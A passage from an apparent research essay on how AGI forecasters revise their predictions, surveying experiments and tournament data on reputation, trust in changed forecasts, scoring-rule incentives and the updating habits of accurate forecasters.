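The experts in these models publish only an answer, without their evidence, whereas AI forecasters usually explain themselves. More detailed numbers alone wouldn't solve the problem. Li points out that if her experts reported probabilities, a mediocre expert would report the probability a smart one would give. An argument is harder to imitate, at least when readers can check it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts can honestly report evidence that bears on the question but not on their own ability. A published test result is that kind of evidence. The conclusion a forecaster draws from it does reflect their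 ability, so reputation can still distort that conclusion.

Publishing reasons can also make it easier to revise a forecast. In the worked example, an expert who ends up right looks worse for having started out wrong, because the audience takes the first mistake as a sign of poor evidence. A forecaster who wrote down their reasons at the time can show that the first forecast was sensible given what everyone knew then. They should therefore face a smaller penalty for changing it, and be less tempted to repeat it, than a forecaster who published only a date.

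But forecasters choose which reasons to give, and a fluent defence of an old forecast can persuade readers who lack the expertise to test it. Public evidence limits this more than private evidence does, because when everyone has read the same report, readers can ask why one forecaster changed their forecast by three years and another did not change theirs at all.

Li's result that smart experts keep revising also requires that they know they are smart. If neither the expert nor the audience knows, she finds that the audience always takes consistency as a sign of ability, and experts repeat their first forecast whenever a smart expert's early evidence is good enough. Few people can know how good they are at forecasting AGI, because they have hardly any resolved forecasts to learn from. Scores on questions that resolve sooner would let forecasters and their readers judge how far to trust the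 forecasters' newer evidence.

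## Laboratory experiments on reputation and changing one's mind

The models of reputation assume that experts can predict how an audience will judge them, and that the audience judges them correctly. Real forecasting records can't show whether either assumption holds, because nobody knows what private evidence a forecaster had. In a laboratory, the experimenter supplies the evidence and can easily see when a report departs from it.

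### The crystal-ball experiment

In the experiment by Meloso and colleagues, each crystal ball has a coloured shell with a coloured core hidden inside. One player, the reporter, sees only the shell and has to forecast the core's colour. Half the time the ball comes from an informative urn, in which shell and core always match. Otherwise it comes from an uninformative urn, in which the shell's colour is unrelated to the core's. The urn represents the expert's ability, and the reporter doesn't know which urn the ball came from. Another player, the evaluator, sees the report, then the core, and estimates the probability that the urn was informative. The reporter earns that probability in euros, so looking well informed is worth up to one euro a round.

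All participants know that most cores are blue, six in ten in some rounds and eight in ten in others. A reporter who sees a blue shell must report blue. A reporter who sees an orange shell can report orange or hide the evidence by reporting blue. Reporters make this choice before the draw.

If the evaluator trusts every report, a correct report earns €0.67 and a wrong one earns nothing. When six cores in ten are blue, a core with an orange shell is 67% likely to be orange, so reporting orange earns €0.44 on average and hiding it by reporting blue earns €0.22. When eight in ten are blue, a core with an orange shell is still 57% likely to be blue, so reporting orange earns €0.29 on average and reporting blue earns €0.38.

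Honest reporting can therefore last only when the outcome is uncertain enough and the evaluator believes enough reporters are honest. If the evaluator expects everyone to say blue, a blue report reveals nothing about the urn and earns €0.50 whatever the core turns out to be, which is more than the €0.44 for honesty. With six blue cores in ten, honesty pays only if the evaluator thinks at least 57% of reporters are honest.

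The main sessions had 94 participants, who kept the same role for 64 rounds. In two further versions, with 47 and 48 people, a computer did the evaluating. One program treated every report as true, and the other started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience. The table shows how often practised reporters chose the honest plan.

| Evaluator | Six cores in ten blue | Eight cores in ten blue |
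|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 49% | 37% |
| Computer that believes every report | 66% | 34% |
| Computer that learns from experience | 47% | 37% |

As the theory predicts, people were more honest when the outcome was less certain. But with human evaluators, they planned to hide contrary evidence about half the time even where honesty could pay. The trusting computer raised honesty by 17 points in that condition, which suggests that people hid evidence partly because they doubted the evaluators would trust them. Given how the human evaluators behaved, honesty was worth only about two cents a round more than hiding.

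Reporters differed widely in ways the averages don't show. About 41% mostly hid orange shells in both conditions, and 30% were mostly honest in both, even when honesty cost them money. Only 15% switched between hiding and honesty as the theory predicts. The incentive seems to have changed the behaviour of a minority, while the rest seem to have followed existing habits.

More surprisingly, the evaluators gave wrong reports too much weight. When most reporters say blue whatever their evidence, a blue report that proves wrong is weak evidence of an uninformative urn. With eight blue cores in ten, an evaluator who knew how often reporters hid their evidence would have put the chance of an informative urn at 55% after a correct blue report and 44% after a wrong one. The human evaluators said 56% and 30% on average. With six in ten, they were close, at 54% and 35% where the right answers were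 57% and 40%. So they reacted most strongly to accuracy in the condition where it was least informative. Meloso and colleagues found that this fits people who take a correct report as a sign of honesty and a wrong one as a sign of lying.

This error helps clients because it makes hiding evidence less attractive. But when eight in ten cores were blue, hiding evidence still earned about ten cents more per round than honesty. Meloso and colleagues, who published the experiment in *Management Science* in 2023, suggest that clients make experts' past accuracy easy to see. An AGI forecaster's audience can't see the outcome yet, so for now it can react only to the report. Reporters in the experiment also made only one report per ball, so it tests whether people shade their reports towards the consensus, but not whether they are reluctant to revise them.

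### What audiences think of people who back down

John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, studied people who had taken a public position and then met evidence against it. They began with a real competition in which 84 start-up founders pitched to investors, who sometimes answered with contrary facts. Only 20 founders changed their position in response. The published figures imply that 11 of those 20 (55%) reached the final, compared with 11 of the 64 who kept their position (17%). Founders who changed their position were therefore about three times as likely to advance. The paper's figure of 5.87 times is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The founders chose whether to change their position, so those who did may have had better businesses or judged the questions better.

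An experiment with 311 online participants removed that problem. Participants played investors and read about a founder whose profit forecast left out labour costs. Half read that he corrected it, and half read that he insisted he was right. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the correction rated him more intelligent (5.1 against 4.0) and less confident (4.5 against 5.7). They were also keener to send him through to the next round (5.0 against 3.5).

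Whether that trade is worth making depends on what the audience wants. In another experiment, 186 people chose between two job candidates, one of whom had changed position in a debate after a moderator presented contrary facts. When the job was engineer, 73% chose the candidate who had changed position, compared with 49% when the job was motivational speaker. A forecaster whose readers want a trusted analyst has more to gain from revising than one whose readers want an advocate for short or long timelines.

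The reason for the change seems to matter too. In a pilot study, 645 people judged someone who had said whether capital punishment deters crime. When a research study contradicted that person, participants rated the person's judgement higher if they changed their mind than if they didn't (4.7 against 3.8). When another participant had expressed the opposite opinion, changing lowered the rating (3.7 against 4.6). The researchers also changed the question, asking for a view based on the evidence in one case and a personal opinion in the other, so the reason wasn't the only difference. Still, the result suggests that readers will think better of a forecaster who moves an AGI date after a new measurement than of one who moves it because respected colleagues have moved theirs. Other forecasters' views can be good evidence, but a forecaster who uses them may look like a follower.

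In all these scenarios, the reader could see that the evidence went against the person's position. Readers of AGI forecasts often disagree about whether new evidence contradicts a forecast, and those who think it is weak may not admire the forecaster for revising.

There is a separate reason to give the backing-down results less weight than usual until other teams have repeated them. In *Data Falsificada (Part 2)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) described evidence of fraud in four other papers co-written by Francesca Gino, one of the four researchers on the backing-down study. They added that, as far as they knew, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data in question. The Many Co-Authors project has since gathered information about where the data in her joint papers came from, but it publishes the co-authors' answers without vetting them.

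### Changed forecasts and wrong forecasts

Weather forecasters face the same choice, but they learn the outcome much sooner. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters warned that historic winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday turned out to be merely windy, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

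*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) reports three experiments in which psychology students at the University of Washington advised schools whether to close for snow. For each of 24 hypothetical weeks, they saw a Monday forecast and a Tuesday forecast of Wednesday's snowfall, made their decision, and learned how much snow fell. They lost two points each time they recommended closing, and six points if they advised a school to stay open and at least six inches fell. To measure how inconsistency and inaccuracy each affected trust, the researchers varied whether Tuesday's forecast matched Monday's and whether Tuesday's proved right. Students rated their trust on a six-point scale.

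| | Experiment 1 (363 students) | Experiment 2 (162) | Experiment 3 (158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust lost when the forecast changed | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Trust lost when the forecast was wrong | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Trust in a changed forecast that proved right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Trust in an unchanged forecast that proved wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency, but the evidence for that weakened as the design improved. In the last experiment, every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch threshold for closing schools. The changed forecast that proved right scored only 0.10 higher than the unchanged one that proved wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. So on average, being wrong still lowered a forecast's score slightly more than changing did.

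Two other results are relevant to regular check-ins. The researchers attributed each run of six forecasts to one named provider, who either always changed the forecast between Monday and Tuesday or never did. They expected students to grow more distrustful of the providers who changed their forecasts, but this happened in only one run. The students also knew to rely mainly on the newer forecast. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.83 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by 0.11.

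The students did take a change in the forecast as a sign of uncertainty, though, and expected a slightly wider range of snowfall after one. When Tuesday's forecast was four inches, which is safely below the threshold, they closed the school 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. It is reasonable to infer uncertainty from a change, and it would be reasonable for AGI dates too.

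The trust ratings that students gave before they knew how much snow had fallen may matter most for long-range forecasts. By then, changing a forecast had already reduced trust by 0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points, almost all of the eventual penalty. The reward for being right came only on Wednesday. An AI forecaster who revises also loses trust at once, but may wait ten years for the reward. The same imbalance made even good experts stubborn in the models of delayed judgement.

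### One revision looks like a trend

Readers also use a forecast's past changes to guess where it will go next. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, told 62 Norwegian students about a climate scientist who in 2013 put the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 at 70%. Some learned that her earlier figure was 60%, and others that it was 80%. They then guessed what she would say in ten years' time. Those who had seen a rise guessed 75% on average, and those who had seen a fall guessed 62%. For sea level, where her latest estimate was 40 centimetres, the guesses were 50 centimetres after a rise from 20 and 37 after a fall from 60.

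If the scientist's forecasts are sound, her next figure should average 70% whichever number came before. If she anchors and moves only part of the way, she will probably have to move again in the same direction, so the students' expectation is reasonable. Hohle and Teigen tested this explanation by telling some of 243 American participants that the forecasts came from a computer model, which has no reputation to protect. About 68% of that group still expected the change to continue, compared with 73% of those who thought a scientist had made the forecasts, so distrust of stubborn humans can't be the main cause.

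The effect can reverse the order of two risks. In an experiment with 210 people, some read that the earthquake risk had risen from 20% to 35% in two weeks in one city and fallen from 60% to 45% in another. They expected the next figures to be about 40% for the first city and 38% for the second. In each condition of the five studies, between 2% and 22% of participants expected the latest forecast to stay the same. In a follow-up, *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2019) found that the effect persisted when readers thought about the forecast more deliberately.

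This affects forecasters who revise honestly. If someone raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 40%, readers may assume it is heading for 50%, and the forecaster could avoid that by revising less than the evidence warrants. Median dates are trickier because readers may be right to expect further movement. The median of the forecaster with a constant 10% chance each year moves a year later for every year without AGI. A forecaster can help by saying whether they expect the next revision to go in the same direction, and why.

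Participants in these experiments guessed about invented scientists, mostly from two numbers and a sentence of background. Readers who follow a forecaster for years have seen many revisions, including some that reversed earlier ones, so they may extrapolate less.

### Defending a view already stated

Not knowing that audiences can respect a change of mind is a poor explanation for why people resist changing theirs. John and colleagues asked 198 participants to imagine either changing or keeping a position after contrary evidence, and to predict how another person would see them. Participants accurately predicted that they would look more intelligent and less confident if they changed.

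The researchers suspected embarrassment instead. They asked 816 people whether money or preserving its culture mattered more to an indigenous community in Chile that had refused payment to make way for a power plant. Each participant then read an interview that supported the opposite answer and could change theirs. Half expected one person to rate their decision, and the other half expected twenty. Their bonus depended on looking either confident or sensible. Of those expecting one rater, 56.3% changed their answer, compared with 50.6% of those expecting twenty. Which quality earned the bonus made no clear difference.

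The evidence that the smaller audience had an effect is weaker than the paper's report of statistical significance suggests. The difference is 5.7 percentage points between groups of about 400, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten. The published coefficients also imply that the effect occurred only among participants paid for one of the two qualities. One interview is weak evidence about a whole community, so many of those who kept their answer may have been right to. The result is consistent with a reluctance to back down in front of a crowd, but it doesn't establish one.

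The timing of accountability may matter more than the size of the audience. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have long argued that people who must justify a view they have already stated tend to look for reasons to defend it. People tend to think more carefully and consider more sides when they haven't yet formed a view and expect to justify it to others whose opinions they don't know. Everyone in the Chilean experiment had already answered, so it didn't test how accountability affects people who have yet to form a view.

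A public AI forecaster is nearly always in that half too. By the time of a quarterly check-in, the old median is on the record, and the forecaster has to explain any change from it. Working out a fresh estimate and writing down the reasons before looking at last quarter's number would reduce the pressure to defend that number, but wouldn't remove it, because nobody can entirely forget their own AGI date. Announcing the review before the evidence comes in would also help, since the forecaster then expects to explain whatever they conclude and not merely to defend what they said before.

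### When people see how the score works

Proper scoring rules are supposed to make all this unnecessary, at least on questions that resolve soon, but the proofs assume that people respond to the incentive as calculated. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether they do, using a scheme that economists regard as one of the best available. It turns a Brier score into a lottery. Someone who reports a probability q that an event will happen gets a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if it does and a 1 − q² chance if it doesn't. In theory, honest reporting is the best strategy for anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

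The experiment used a task with a known right answer. Undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh learned that a computer would pick a red urn or a blue urn with a stated probability, such as eight in ten for red, and then reported the chance that it had picked red. These are the lotteries on offer to someone who knows that the chance is 80%:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
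|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% loses five points if the urn is red and gains fifteen if it is blue. Anyone who compares the two outcomes without weighting them by their probabilities will find 70% attractive, but the expected loss is one percentage point, or eight cents. Slightly stale forecasts also lose little, because the penalty for small errors is so flat.

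One version of the experiment showed participants these chances for any report they were considering and told them that honesty gave the best overall chance. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier account of the work, found that more than 40% of the reports in this version were false and only 15% of participants told the truth throughout. The false reports tended towards 50%. When the researchers withheld the figures, false reports became much less common and this tendency disappeared. So participants understood the question, and the explanation of the reward led them to report falsely.

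A third group started without the figures, but at the end of each round they saw the lotteries they had earned. They began about as truthful as the people who never saw any figures, became less truthful as they learned more, and ended up as untruthful as the fully informed group. A calculator that combined the two columns into an overall chance removed the lean towards 50%, but false reports stayed common. When the researchers offered the same lotteries with no mention of beliefs, most people still failed to pick the one with the highest chance of winning.

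The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Without the figures, they again found that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain the difference. With the figures, the reports no longer showed a gap in confidence.

Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under another method, BDM, and attributed this to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the tests to date in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Meloso and colleagues paid their evaluators with the same lottery scheme, which may have distorted their results. But it can't explain the evaluators' over-reaction to wrong reports, because a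 pull towards 50% would have made them too lenient, and they were too harsh.

Danz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in participants' revised beliefs after they drew balls from the chosen urn. Suppose a forecaster always reports a probability four-fifths as far from 50% as their true belief. A rise in belief from 20% to 70% would be reported as a rise from 26% to 66%. Every revision shrinks by a fifth, and movement, which depends on squared changes, shrinks by 36%. A reader would think the forecaster was holding on to an old forecast, when they had updated fully and were hedging against a bad score.

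Platforms that explain their scores, as Metaculus does with formulas and worked examples, may therefore be encouraging the hedging they want to prevent. Publishing the rules is still worthwhile, because outsiders found the flaw in Good Judgment Open's rule by examining it. But a platform could start by telling forecasters that reporting their belief gives the best expected score, and keep the tables on a separate page. It could also show forecasters their expected score at their own probability, instead of the current two numbers, one for Yes and one for No. The calculator's mixed results suggest that this would help only somewhat.

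It is unclear how far these results apply to serious forecasters. The students played ten rounds for a few dollars, while serious forecasters answer hundreds of questions and can learn that hedging loses them points. Under the steeper penalties of Metaculus's log score, someone who believes 99% can also expect to lose more by shading towards the middle, but the loss from a surprise looks more frightening too.

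## Forecasting tournaments: how often and how far accurate forecasters move

The students in those experiments forecast the colour of an urn for a few dollars. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast real political events for months at a time and could change their numbers whenever they liked. Their records show how often accurate forecasters revise their numbers and by how much.

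### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, organised the tournament. Five university teams answered the same questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the project beat a simple average of the crowd by training people against common errors, organising teams and prediction markets, gathering the best forecasters into elite teams, and refining how it combined individual forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin took their 3,408 volunteers from this project.

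Volunteers spent about two hours on psychological and political tests before they could enter the tournament. The project then randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes teams of about 15 people who shared news articles, argued about the evidence, and were more accurate than people working alone.

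The project's Brier score ran from 0 to 2, double the scale used so far. The project scored each forecaster's standing forecast every day and averaged the daily scores. For questions a forecaster skipped, and for days before their first forecast, it filled in the average score of the other people in their experimental group. This removed the reason a plain average gives forecasters to avoid uncertain questions, because anyone who skipped one would receive the group's score, which would also be bad. But the average only included days until the question resolved, a flaw that Sempere and Lawsen later found on Good Judgment Open.

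The rewards for accuracy were one of the fifty places on a group's leaderboard and, for the top 2% each season, the title of superforecaster and an invitation to join an elite team. Everyone who forecast at least 25 questions received a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first two seasons and $250 in the last two, regardless of their accuracy or how often they updated.

The score gave people only a slight reason to revise. If the forecaster in the earlier example, whose belief has moved from 20% to 35%, updates halfway through a question, their expected score on it improves by 0.0225. If they answer a hundred questions, that one update improves their season average by about 0.0002, compared with a typical average of around 0.36. Most people who kept their forecasts current probably did so because they enjoyed it or cared about their rank.

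### Many small steps

Mellers and colleagues analysed two seasons, with 743 participants and 199 events, and found that people who updated more often were more accurate. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues used all four seasons and measured separately how often people revise, how far they move, and how often they re-enter their current number. For example, a forecaster might give Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power, enter 25% again, move to 45% and then drop to 9%. That counts as three forecasts and one confirmation, with an average step of 28 points.

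The main sample was 515 people who worked without seeing anyone else's forecasts and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The study scored them on 481 questions. On average, they answered 113 questions and revised their forecasts on only 43. They averaged 2.0 forecasts per question, counting the first, and moved an average of 20 percentage points at a time, which is close to what we would expect from the inaction band.

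Once in their elite teams, the 175 superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time. About four revisions of 11 points have a total squared movement of 0.050, compared with 0.040 for one revision of 20 points. This comparison is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that superforecasters had similar total squared movement, in smaller steps.

Atanasov and colleagues split the 515 forecasters at the median on both habits, using one set of questions, and scored them on another. In the table, calibration error measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from how often the events happen. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster distinguishes events that happen from events that don't.

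| Updating habit | Forecasters | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent steps | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent steps | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent steps | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent steps | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Making small revisions and revising often seem to help at different times. People who took small steps had better first forecasts, but their advantage had shrunk to about a third of its initial size by their last forecasts. Frequent revisers started out no better than anyone else but had much better last forecasts. Someone who starts near a good answer needs to change it less, and someone who keeps revising has a recent forecast when the question closes.

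Forecasts made closer to a question's resolution are much more accurate. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that average accuracy in a later IARPA tournament rose steadily over the last twelve weeks before a question resolved. In the Good Judgment data, a forecast made when a question closed scored about 0.73 standard deviations better than one made when it opened. After Atanasov and colleagues adjusted for timing, frequent updaters still scored about 0.1 standard deviations better, so having newer forecasts explained only part of their advantage.

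The evidence about re-entering the same number is much weaker. Atanasov and colleagues report that forecasters who did this more were less accurate, but the correlation with the Brier score, where lower is better, was only 0.03. The association appears more clearly when the analysis holds constant how often and how far forecasters revise, because people who confirm often also tend to revise often, and frequent revision goes with accuracy. Even then, the predicted score was 0.37 for someone who confirmed 37% of the time and 0.35 for someone who confirmed 1% of the time. The association could be due to chance among superforecasters, and also in the main sample after accounting for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

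Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared several signs of skill across seasons of the same tournament. Accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.57 for average step size, with smaller steps linked to better accuracy, and 0.52 for the number of forecasts per question.

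The correlations in the earlier study were lower, at 0.45 for step size and 0.32 for frequency. Karvetski and colleagues measured habits and accuracy in the same season, whereas Atanasov and colleagues measured each on a separate set of questions. The 2026 study also multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, which favours people who are active in general. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how well updating habits predict skill.

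### Whether larger steps would have helped

Even if accurate people take small steps, that alone doesn't show that everyone should. To test whether smaller steps would improve people's accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues took each person's sequence of forecasts, made every change up to 30% larger or smaller, and scored the new final forecast. For the person who went from 25% to 45% to 9%, making the changes 30% larger gives 51% and then about 4%. Making them 30% smaller gives 39% and then about 14%.

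Making everyone's changes 20–30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%, while making them smaller worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. Even people who made small changes would have gained 0.7% from larger ones. So the volunteers under-reacted to news only slightly. Choosing the right people mattered far more than correcting the size of their changes, since the last forecasts of people who made small changes scored 0.22 on average, compared with 0.29 for people who made large ones.

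The movement test seems to give a conflicting result. Atanasov and colleagues applied it to the same people and found too much movement on average, which usually suggests over-reaction. The excess was 0.074 for people who made large updates and 0.006 for people who made small ones, and the smaller figure could differ from zero by chance.

Both results can be true, because a forecaster can respond too strongly to each piece of news and still end up too cautious. The simulation uses only the final forecast, while the movement test counts every change along the way. Suppose someone starts at 30%, rises to 60%, falls to 10%, and the answer is No. Their squared movement is 0.35, including the final drop to zero, while a sound forecaster starting at 30% should average 0.21. They would still have scored better by finishing at 5%.

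### Habits, skill and cause

Measuring habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other removes an important source of error. A surprising outcome forces a big revision and also ruins the score, so using the same questions for both measurements would have made bad luck look like poor judgement. Across fifty random splits, the habits were stable, with a correlation between the two halves of 0.98 for how often people revised and 0.79 for how far they moved, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

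Splitting the questions cannot show that frequent updates and small steps cause accuracy, because the same people answered both halves. Frequent updaters logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. People who took small steps scored higher on tests of reasoning. Any of these traits could improve forecasts directly. Frequency and step size also lost much of their predictive power once the analysis included a person's accuracy on the first set of questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe such relationships as correlational and more useful to organisers looking for talent than to forecasters trying to improve.

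The training experiment comes closer to showing cause, because the project chose at random who received the training. The course took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, and revise for new events and the passage of time. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group in each of the four years.

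Training also changed how people updated. Trained forecasters revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Their steps were 12% smaller, a difference less likely to be due to chance, even though the course never told anyone to take small steps. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps account for 29% of the gain in accuracy (with an uncertainty range of 9% to 55%) and more frequent revision for 17% (with a range that includes zero).

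Those shares assume that nothing else affects both step size and accuracy, which randomising the training cannot guarantee. If training improves a forecaster's first estimate, that estimate raises their score and also leaves less to correct later. Smaller steps would then be a by-product of the better first estimate. This is quite likely, given the finding that small steps go with good first forecasts. A forecaster who wanted to copy the trained group should therefore work on the first estimate and let the size of later revisions follow from it.

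### Judging people by their method or their results

In its last season, the project ran a trial to test the effect of rewarding good habits directly. It randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be judged only on the accuracy of their forecasts, only on their method, or on both equally. All received the same training and could answer up to 137 questions over ten months.

Half of the method score came from four habits that had correlated with accuracy in the first three seasons: making more forecasts per question, putting more links in explanations, clicking on more news stories and writing more detailed comments. The other half came from how trained forecasters outside the trial rated participants' explanations. Participants knew in general terms how the score worked, but not which habits counted.

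The forecasters judged on method were the least accurate and the most persuasive. The project measured persuasion by showing their explanations to other forecasters and counting how often a reader then changed their own forecast.

| What the group answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led a reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
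| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction about 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. Persuasive explanations did not make their updates more accurate.

Individuals judged on method scored only slightly worse than those judged on accuracy. The gap was smaller than the one between the groups' averages and barely distinguishable from chance. The two groups were about equally accurate on early-season questions, and the difference appeared on later ones. The people judged on accuracy received scores about three times a month as questions resolved, and they seem to have learned from this feedback.

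The project rewarded more frequent updating, along with three other habits and the ratings, but the rewarded group did not become more accurate. This is a reason to doubt that paying people to update would make them better forecasters. However, the trial did not test a reward for updating alone, and the participants didn't know that updating counted. A different method score might also have worked better.

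Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between readers' ratings from that season and the accuracy of the forecasts. Readers favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of individual forecasts. The researchers then used a language model to look for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as over-simplifying or writing an explanation that did not fit the number given. A combined score from those patterns had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts. It was better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best.

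Readers mostly judge public AI forecasters as the second group was judged, on their explanations, because nobody can yet score an AGI date. A quarterly update with a long write-up gives readers more to judge. The trial suggests that being judged this way makes forecasters more convincing but not more accurate. Judging people on results worked better, but it needs questions that resolve often.

### Questions on which the crowd moved most

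Data from Metaculus seem to show the opposite of the tournament data. Among 1,374 yes-or-no questions resolved as of March 2023, the crowd's forecast tended to score worse on questions where it had moved more, with a correlation of 0.26 between total movement and the Brier score. The correlation was similar for the 33 questions about AI, at 0.28, but with so few questions it could easily be chance. Taken at face value, these correlations suggest that updating makes forecasts worse.

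Forecasters who discussed the result offered several explanations. Questions with many surprises are harder. People may update more on subjects they care about, where they also have stronger biases. They may also read sources that all lean the same way, so that each update takes them further from the truth. The forecasters also suggested that movement mostly reflects disagreement between early and late forecasters, but the analysis counted only the second half of the time each question was open, to try to limit this.

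Differences in question difficulty alone could produce the correlation, even if everyone updated perfectly. A sound forecaster's expected Brier score and expected total movement both equal p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for a question that starts at 5% and 0.24 for one that starts at 40%. Uncertain questions should therefore have more movement and worse scores.

Surprises strengthen the pattern. If a forecast stands at 10% and the event happens, the squared movement and the Brier score at 10% are both 0.81. If it doesn't happen, both are 0.01. Questions where forecasts moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified also had worse scores for the same reason, since a surprise always produces excess movement.

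The tournament finding avoids this problem because Atanasov and colleagues compared people with others who answered the same questions. People who revise most often can do better than their rivals even though everyone does badly on the questions that require the most revision. Large changes in AI forecasts are therefore not enough reason to distrust a forecaster.

The Metaculus data offer weak evidence that the crowd may over-react on AI questions. Its total movement was about 25% larger than the fall in its uncertainty on all questions, and about 50% larger on AI questions. Neither figure was distinguishable from chance, and both include questions about dates and quantities, for which the movement identity does not strictly hold.

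### From 81 days to AGI

The median question in the Good Judgment sample lasted 81 days. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), another reanalysis of the project's data, reports that the project's forecasts were made 1 to 549 days ahead. Even so, Mellers and colleagues listed the long delay before feedback as one of the task's difficulties. A forecaster who gives AGI a median of 2035 may wait for feedback six times as long as the longest of those forecasts. The trial's finding that people learned from their scores therefore probably applies to AI questions that resolve within months, but not to AGI dates.

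The tournament is more useful for identifying forecasters worth following. Updating habits are stable, and readers can observe them before long questions resolve. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using these habits where outcomes are far off, as with disruptive technologies. But the people they measured did not expect to be judged by these habits. A public forecaster who learned that small, frequent changes look skilful could easily make them.

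Atanasov and colleagues discuss a 2009 study by Fildes and others of experts who adjusted statistical forecasts in supply-chain planning. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones improved them, perhaps because the experts made small changes mainly to show that they were paying attention. A forecaster who must publish something every quarter is also tempted to make small changes for this reason.

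Small steps may also be a poor sign of skill when evidence arrives in large pieces. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to fields such as clinical trials, where a few announcements contain most of the information. AI forecasting is somewhat like this, as METR's findings in the autumn of 2026 showed. In the tournament, small steps were also most clearly linked to accuracy on questions where nothing happened by the deadline, which made up 73% of the total. On the rest, the link was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. Frequent updating was linked to accuracy about equally in both groups. Whether AI forecasters respond to news is therefore probably a better sign of skill than how smoothly their numbers move.

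The tournament measured updates in percentage points, which are hard to compare with changes in a median year because the size of those changes depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. An AGI forecaster who wants readers to compare their updates with those in the tournament could publish the probability of AGI by a fixed date alongside the median.

The tournament's forecasters also chose when to revisit their forecasts. How often they updated therefore reflects interest, free time and a sense that something had changed, none of which a compulsory check-in provides. The project never assigned people to revisit their forecasts weekly, monthly or quarterly, so its data cannot show whether a schedule would improve accuracy. A schedule might make inattentive forecasters update outdated forecasts, which the results on last forecasts suggest would help. It might equally lead more people to confirm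 their forecasts without reconsidering them.

An unchanged forecast at a scheduled quarterly check-in also doesn't show that a forecaster has the habit of confirming old forecasts, which went with slightly worse scores in the tournament. Tournament forecasters never had to re-enter an old number, and their most common change was 10 points, followed by 5. With no news, the constant-hazard forecaster's 41% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 should fall by only about two points a quarter. Someone who rounds to the nearest five points will therefore honestly publish the same number at some check-ins and drop by five at another.

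## Economists and analysts who revise on a calendar

Unlike tournament volunteers, who revised when they chose, economists at banks, consultancies and universities often revise because a survey asks them to. The American Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected their forecasts every quarter since 1968. Bloomberg, the financial data company, shows its users each institution's current inflation forecast and the date it last changed. Stock analysts forecast company profits under their own names and revise as each results day approaches. These are the longest records of people revising forecasts on a schedule.

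### Nordhaus's test

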